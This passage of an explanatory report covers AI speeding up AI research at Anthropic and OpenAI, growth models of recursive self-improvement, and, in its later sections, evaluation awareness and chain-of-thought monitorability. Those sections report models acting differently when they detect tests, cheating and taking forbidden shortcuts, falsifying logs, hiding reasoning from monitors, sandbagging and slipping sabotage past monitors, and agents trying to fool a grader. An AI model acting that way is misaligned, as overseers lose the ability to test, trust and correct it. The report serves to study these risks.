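People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*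 (2026). One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

These are recollections from a small group, and people may remember their own part best. But the recollections fit METR's finding that AI at Anthropic works mainly as an assistant.

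### Code shares and other company measures

AI companies had published their own measures before either study. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Tom's Hardware points out that the figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

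In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The improvement is very large, but the task has a clear score, and METR would expect the most rapid progress on tasks of that kind.

Anthropic later introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index measures automated research more directly than a count of code does, but each rating requires a judgment about what counts as leading, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

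OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and said on 6 September that it had succeeded. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But agents still failed on about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so a researcher couldn't hand over several days of work and expect it to be right. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

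TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that increases in research activity don't by themselves establish faster scientific progress. The same is true of spending. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. The researchers evidently find the agents useful, but OpenAI pays for them.

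### Why staff report much larger gains

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

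The two figures can both be roughly right. Suppose that AI speeds up a share f of the company's work by a factor of s and does nothing for the rest. The whole then goes faster by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, overall speed rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.042), or about 1.85. The half is only an illustration, since nobody outside Anthropic knows the real share. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the overall speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. If AI sped up 90% of the work by the same factor of 12, the company would move 5.7 times as fast. Automating the remaining tasks can therefore matter more than further speeding up the tasks AI already does well.

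A programmer who finishes in an hour what used to take 12 may then have to wait for an experiment to run or for a colleague to review the code. People may also spend the time they save on work that wasn't previously worth the effort. They then produce much more, but the extra output is worth less than the original work. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that eight times as much code at Anthropic doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

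People may also answer a different question from the one the company needs answered. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* explained that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Redwood thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) found in its survey work that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions like this accurately.

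More concretely, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its size, losing 40% of its members would be worth it only if agents made the others at least 1.67 times as productive (1/0.6). The trade is hypothetical and a real team's output isn't exactly proportional to its size, but 1.67 is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the 12 in the Slack polls.

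### Thresholds for automated research

Anthropic and OpenAI both have capability thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps researchers, relative to their 2024 baseline, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

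OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rating of High. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have OpenAI's latest internal model than a mid-career engineer together with a 2024 model, according to Infobae. This supports the rating, although the sample is small and the choice was hypothetical. OpenAI's research is still far from the fivefold speed-up associated with a Critical rating, based on the figures it has published.

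Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains.

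METR reviewed both the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report and a private one. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

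Based on her reading of her METR colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the dramatic-acceleration threshold appears to have been crossed already.

She may be right, but METR's 1.9 isn't enough to tell, because it compares Anthropic with its own past rather than with what it would be doing without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the change, it has made research about 1.7 times as fast since October 2025. But AI was already helping before then, and if it had already made research 15% faster, its total effect now would be about 1.95 times. That is almost exactly a doubling, and a small change to either assumption could move the estimate above or below two.

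On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish a report "in the coming weeks" analyzing its own pace and where it stands against its policy. To make that report convincing, Anthropic would have to specify which comparison its threshold uses. Otherwise it could accept METR's measurement and still deny that it had crossed the threshold.

### Reporting on internal models and protecting their use

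Outsiders would learn of an acceleration sooner if companies had to disclose the abilities of their unreleased models. They currently see a model's scores only when the company releases the model or agrees to a study. Adding three internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from 1.7 to 1.9.

McCandlish's objection to revealing what drives the speed-up applies much less to publishing results. A company could publish an internal model's benchmark scores and the date it finished training without explaining how it trained the model. Rivals would learn that such progress is possible, which might encourage them to try harder, but they wouldn't learn how to achieve it. To obtain the more sensitive evidence, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials could then read METR's full report, though they would have to keep it from Anthropic's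 competitors.

OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track how much AI is speeding up their research and to publish the results regularly. In its first report on the subject, *Research acceleration* (2026), it argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the companies and how they drive research there. Regular figures would help most if every company measured against the same earlier period, included its internal models and kept some tests unchanged from one report to the next. Without such rules, the figures of 1.9 and 1.17 will remain hard to compare.

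Companies also have reasons to overstate or understate the numbers, as they do when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outside body could reduce this problem by choosing the tests or checking the underlying data.

The risk from automated AI research begins when a company's own staff start to use the model. Developers can add protections against most other dangerous capabilities just before release, because customers are the main source of risk, but that would be too late here. A model that writes most of a company's code could introduce flaws into the software that trains or monitors its successor, either by mistake or because it has learned to pursue a goal of its own. Besides publishing measurements, developers would therefore need to test a model before giving it wide internal access, limit what it can change, and have a person or a separate system review its work on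 training and security code.

Speed is the main difficulty. METR published its view of the 15 July models 16 weeks later, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more. No company is likely to wait that long before using each new model. A short set of tests before first use, followed by a longer study, would be more realistic, but it might leave very little time for the tests. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September lasted ten business days. METR called it preliminary, although it addressed the most important question here, which is whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research.

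A developer that delays even briefly loses some of the advantage it built the model to get. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A rule on internal deployment that bound every frontier developer would remove much of that objection.

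## Whether faster AI research could feed on itself

If AI has made Anthropic's research nearly twice as fast, the better models that research produces might speed it up again. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But discoveries usually get harder to make as a field advances, so whether research keeps speeding up depends on whether AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty.

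Part of the current dispute over recursive self-improvement is about what the term means. In a July note, METR (2026) pointed out that some people use it for any contribution AI makes to its own development, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating, or for research with no people involved. OpenAI defines it as AI accelerating the development of future AI, which is already happening. Anthropic means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and said in June that "we are not there yet". The two companies could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

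Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask more precisely whether the acceleration of AI progress could become self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep speeding progress up even if a company's staff and computing power stopped growing. People who agree on this definition still disagree about the answer.

### The growth model

The argument for a self-sustaining acceleration is that AI does more and more of the research, better AI does it faster, and the gains outrun the growing difficulty of new discoveries. AI agents at OpenAI already complete a rising share of research tasks, and METR credits AI with most of the current acceleration at Anthropic. But nobody has shown that the gains will keep outrunning the difficulty. Economists study that question with Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation in general.

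Let S be the quality of a company's AI software, meaning how much the company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power. When S doubles, the company can train an equally good model with half the computing power, or run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. The model assumes that

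growth rate of S = constant × E^λ × S^(−β)

where E is research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is lower, the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β sets how quickly discoveries get harder as S rises.

If AI does all the research, effort rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1.

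Take λ = 1. If r = 2, then β = 0.5, and every doubling of S raises the growth rate by a factor of √2. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.71 of the time of the one before. The sum 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + … comes to about 3.4, so unlimited doublings would fit into 3.4 times the length of the first. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With a first doubling of 12 months, the model gives these times:

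| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

Unlimited doublings are impossible in practice, so if r were above 1, something outside the equation would eventually stop the process. The equation assumes that λ and β never change, and it has no delay and no separate terms for experiments or data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay, because a company can't benefit from a better model until it has trained and deployed it.

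Even with an r below 1, progress could still jump sharply when AI first takes over all the research, because the company would suddenly have far more researchers. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a calculation from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in which r is 0.7, computing power stays fixed, and the first year after full automation brings 3.5 years' worth of progress. The figure depends on the calculation's other assumptions, but it illustrates how progress could be very fast for a year without an intelligence explosion.

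### How strong the feedback is now

Researchers can estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, the dividing line. The true value could easily be higher or lower. Studies they review put the yearly gain in efficiency between 1.5-fold, for small models, and tenfold. With the same threefold growth in effort, r would range from 0.4 to 2.1.

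AI doesn't do all the research yet, so the strength of the feedback today also depends on how much a better model raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues measure models with Epoch's index, on which one extra point corresponds to about 15% more software efficiency. If r is 1, that point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and a survey of Anthropic's staff suggested that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably below 9%. But if r were 2.1, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and a 9% gain would be enough. The published evidence therefore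 suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, but doesn't rule out the opposite.

METR's finding two months later of a near-doubling at Anthropic is compatible with this estimate. If a point brings 9% where 15% is needed, each extra 1% of growth in efficiency later adds about 0.6% more, then 0.36%, and so on. As long as the company keeps adding staff and computing power at its usual rate, growth would climb to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times what it would have been without feedback, and stay there. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come from a loop that soon levels off or from the early stage of one that keeps accelerating.

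### Possible bottlenecks

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while most of the rest went into experiments. If AI produces ideas faster than a company can test them, the extra ideas add little.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's results rule out only the extreme version of this objection. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in its training compute, so extra research labour must help at least somewhat. He finds it more plausible that limited computing power would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, but Anthropic's doubling is too small to test that.

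Some new methods also improve results only in very large training runs. A company with a fixed supply of chips would then run short of useful discoveries, however many AI researchers it had. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past advances have mostly benefited large runs, which makes this one of the better-supported objections. The usual reply is that better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. But that loop is slower because it requires building data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

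Tasks that only people can do well could also slow down the rest of the research. Researchers often cite "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, as an example. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that models' taste can improve along with their other abilities, though a good record on single decisions doesn't mean a model could direct a research programme for months.

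AI may also improve some parts of model training much more than others, and the parts that improve least would then limit the total gain, just as unautomated work limits a company's overall speed. Some parts can improve only so much. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its full speed, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that stall unless AI starts to improve the remaining parts too.

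Data could run short in a similar way. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. A company can filter a body of text well only once. AI could instead build new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's agents still succeed at that kind of work less than a third of the time.

Other sceptics expect many small losses to add up. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as a company adds more agents and computing power, more of the agents' work is wasted or repeated, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the newsletter technologik, adds that AI companies need customers to adopt their systems, which takes time however fast the research goes. Slow adoption would delay the economic effects, but it is a weaker objection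 to fast research inside a company, which can use its own model straight away.

Contrary to these objections, METR found, with low confidence, no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. Mowshowitz also quotes METR's conclusion that there is a "significant risk" of even faster acceleration, and its warning that it may be missing important bottlenecks. The finding is a reason to take 2027 seriously, but it is little evidence of what would happen at five or ten times the old pace.

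### The case for an explosion in 2027

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic implies a much larger increase in how fast its researchers work. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. The training runs did not grow faster than before, so methods had to improve about two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double.

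Better methods require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also makes further discoveries harder sooner, so after several months researchers would need to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly 12-fold gain. Cotra argues that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

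The agreement between ten and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused most of the doubling, and METR gives the staff polls very little weight. The result also depends heavily on how much labour matters. By one estimate, salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour mattered only in that proportion, researchers would need to work 8 to 27 times as fast even if discoveries got no harder. A figure near the top of that range would be reason to doubt that AI caused so much of the acceleration. Mother Jones reports that Cotra wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

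The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, also changed its forecasts because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

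Their methods give different dates. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, while extending the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026, and a later date when the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

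These dates are not independent, because several of the methods rely on the same figures from Anthropic. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group could not establish why its model had been so far off, which is a reason to be careful with its new dates too. It published them eight days before OpenAI reported a much smaller increase in its own pace. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. That estimate seems a fairer reading of evidence from one company, though it is still high enough to matter a great deal for policy.

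OpenAI then released figures that suggest faster progress. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, and loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it does so. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

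This is better evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has sped up than that AI caused the speedup. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation only in part. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI accepts its test data are limited. The measure also misses a lot of capability. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came out nearly three years later and could do far more.

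Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks AI could rapidly find many fundamental improvements to pretraining "as soon as 2027", because people have often overlooked simple ideas for years. His example is mathematics, where one upgraded model began to answer long-standing questions in quick succession. This gives his view some support, but the comparison is imperfect because a new training method needs experiments, while a mathematician can check a proof without a data centre.

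### The case for slower progress

The strongest evidence for the sceptics is that the acceleration doesn't appear in Epoch's public index and is much smaller in OpenAI's own figures. Ramez Naam's doubts about how well benchmarks reflect real work support their case. Recent gains have also depended on huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue.

Davidson takes the possibility of an explosion seriously. METR's report made him much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks continued acceleration "could still go either way". Forecasters were more doubtful before this year's evidence. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress, measured as combined growth in computing power and software efficiency, would triple in speed by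 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%.

Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration could stay mostly confined to tasks whose answers a computer can check. The wider economy would then change less than the benchmarks suggest. That would be only partly reassuring, because AI could still improve quickly at attacking networks, since a computer can check whether an attack has worked.

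### Why speed is dangerous

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that each faster cycle leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic's models already arrive faster than METR can study them, and if the pace doubled again, several newer models would arrive before an 11-week study ended.

Testers also design tests around the abilities they know about. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of pretraining loss. He expects new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. With slower progress, researchers could discover a new ability in one model and have a test ready for the next.

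AI can also speed up safety research, and OpenAI's staff spent 77% more time on safety and alignment in September than in January. Even so, Pachocki doubts that this work will keep up if pretraining accelerates as much as it might. Some protections can't go much faster because governments need time to pass laws. Meanwhile, a company or country with a small lead could gain a large advantage.

Anthropic recognises part of the problem in its policy, and plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all activity inside its AI development by the time AI doubles the pace of its own progress. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. If METR is right, the protections may already be late.

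### What to watch in 2027

The most useful evidence would be a second acceleration. Based on the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, the pace should level off at two or three times its old rate. If Anthropic reached four or five times the old rate without faster growth in computing power, Cotra and Kokotajlo would probably be right about the feedback.

The AI Futures Project's forecast is easier to check. If companies still rely on people for their main research ideas at the end of 2027, the forecast will be wrong, unless there was a deliberate slowdown. A high success rate for agents on routine tasks wouldn't confirm it.

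How companies divide their computing power between coding agents and experiments would help settle whether experiments are the bottleneck. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If experiments are the bottleneck, companies should eventually stop increasing the agents' share, because extra tests would be more useful than extra ideas. For pretraining, a larger set of test data would show whether Ord is right about the curve, and figures from other companies would show whether OpenAI is unusual.

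The price of computing power is a check that doesn't depend on the companies' own reports. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this price should rise towards the value of the work AI can do. It has usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote in spring 2026. Customer demand also pushes the price up, so a further rise would support the case for an explosion only if AI companies were buying the extra capacity for their own research.

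## Models that recognise tests and reasoning that is harder to read

AI companies judge how a new model will behave mainly by testing it and reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Tests lose much of their value if a model recognises them and acts differently, and the reasoning is a poor guide if it leaves out what the model is really doing. Either failure would be worse in one respect than a dangerous new skill such as hacking, because it would weaken the evidence about every other danger. A company might not discover that its model exceeds its instructions until it has given the model access to real systems.

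### How evaluation awareness grew

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It became hard to ignore in 2025, when OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train models not to scheme. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that the training cut "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information, from 13% to 0.4% in o3. OpenAI cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for part of the fall.

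The researchers then looked for the origin of this awareness. In one experimental stage of o3's reinforcement learning, which came before any safety training and included no alignment exercises, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a broader habit that grew at the same time. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about how someone will score or monitor the work, beyond what the task itself mentions. Metagaming also increased on hard engineering tests. In at least one test, the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

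Reinforcement learning probably encourages metagaming because a model that thinks about the scorer often gets a higher score. In an extreme example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July spent days trying to fool a grader that OpenAI wasn't using. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models as well, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

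### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to detect whether a model recognises a test is to have a second model read its reasoning and flag any mention of one. This misses cases in which the tested model recognises the test but doesn't write that down. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

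Researchers look for unwritten awareness in a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside it as it works. Some of these patterns correspond to recognisable ideas, such as being in a test. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 this way, an investigator with tools for reading the patterns reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

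Researchers can estimate how test awareness affects a model's behaviour by changing that awareness and comparing the results. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, weakening an internal pattern linked to tests cut the model's stated awareness from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, and raised its misbehaviour from 0% to between 1 and 9%, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, also reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common. These experiments are the best evidence that some good test results depended on the model's awareness of being tested.

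A change in stated awareness is hard to interpret without such an experiment. A rise could mean that a model is being careful and open, since Anthropic allows Claude to mention that it suspects a test as long as it behaves as if the consequences may be real. It could also mean that the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking. A fall is ambiguous too. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of samples late in the experimental stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to act well for good reasons or to keep quiet about its metagaming. They were still working on a way to tell which.

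Forkast reports a similar fall between later models. Apollo found explicit references to being in an alignment test in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint (a version saved during training). The lower figure is not very reassuring, because METR had caught Sol cheating unusually often.

### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use

In early December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warned that more capable models are better at noticing signs of a test, such as inconsistent tool responses or an obstacle that seems deliberately placed. A setting that looked real to earlier models may look artificial to newer ones. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説* describes an OpenAI chart in which newer and higher-end models showed more awareness on every test.

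The warning draws on a study published a month earlier. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from anonymised records of real use of OpenAI's Codex agent. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). If the models had been behaving better because they were being tested, they should have done better in the test.

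The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, and in 4.6 to 23.5% of the real cases. But recognising the test mattered less than guessing its purpose:

| What the model thought the test measured | Share of runs in which it respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists malicious instructions planted in its material (the opposite) | 22.8% |
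| All runs | 46.1% |

A model that took the warning for a planted trick ignored it, believing this was the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose of the evaluation raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. A model's guess about the purpose therefore probably affects its behaviour. The main comparison is less certain because the test cases only roughly match the real ones and six models are a small sample.

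The direction of the gap is good news about these models in real use, but it makes the test harder to trust. Suppose a model guesses the purpose correctly in half of its runs and guesses the opposite in the other half. With the success rates in the table, it would score about 42%. A later model that always guessed correctly would score 61%, even if it behaved no differently in real work.

Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, showed the more familiar pattern of behaving better when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, describes a task designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version,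 Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

A test that Fable 5.2 always recognised could therefore understate its cheating on this task by a factor of almost five. The work took only a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also conflicts with Hsu and Arnesen less than it seems to, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

### How written reasoning became a means of oversight

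Since late 2024, developers have trained frontier models to write out a chain of thought before answering, because working through a problem in steps improves results. The chain of thought is mostly in ordinary language, so a person or a second model can check it for signs of cheating. It can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, and a motive that the action alone wouldn't show. Most of what investigators know about why the July agents attacked Hugging Face comes from the agents' written reasoning.

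Monitorability is how well observers can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. It depends partly on whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the model's answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because when only the final answer is scored, the model can write its reasoning in any way that helps it reach that answer. During o3's training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whoever was judging it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after extensive reading by hand, and a monitor looking for the word "test" would have missed them.

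Scoring the reasoning can make the problem worse. If a developer lowers the score whenever a model writes that it plans to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the plan or by cheating without mentioning it. In both cases, the developer sees reasoning that doesn't mention cheating. If the cheating goes undetected, the second option scores higher, so training will favour it. By September 2025, OpenAI and other researchers had called readable reasoning a promising but fragile safeguard and urged developers to avoid training that might weaken it.

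Developers can test for one kind of hidden reasoning, in which a model encodes information in its exact choice of words. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for this by having another copy learn from reworded versions of its reasoning, since rewording would destroy such a code. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, the score on mathematics problems stayed at about 86% with the reworded text and fell to 16% with no reasoning. Most of the useful content was therefore in the plain meaning. The test can't show whether the model wrote down everything that influenced it.

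### Astra's reduced monitorability

In September, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes there. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. This control matters because a model without it will tend to reveal its plans in its reasoning even if it has something to hide.

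When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but OpenAI says its other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI has also seen no sign of a hidden code in the reasoning. It therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since on a hard task a model has to write out its working, which a monitor can read.

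Astra's design may weaken that reassurance. Forkast reports that the model uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next piece of text. This lets it do more of its thinking without words. If the report is right, Astra can do a wider range of tasks without revealing its reasoning than a conventional model of similar ability can, and that range could grow as developers add more internal passes.

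OpenAI calls keeping the chain of thought monitorable a core goal of its research, but says the findings also show the need for methods that don't depend on it. Despite the loss of monitorability, OpenAI released Astra, and it monitors every external use in which the model has tools. This gives the company more chances to catch bad actions but doesn't make the reasoning easier to read.

### The concerns inside OpenAI and Anthropic

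On 24 November, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' most advanced internal models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The debate also covered whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

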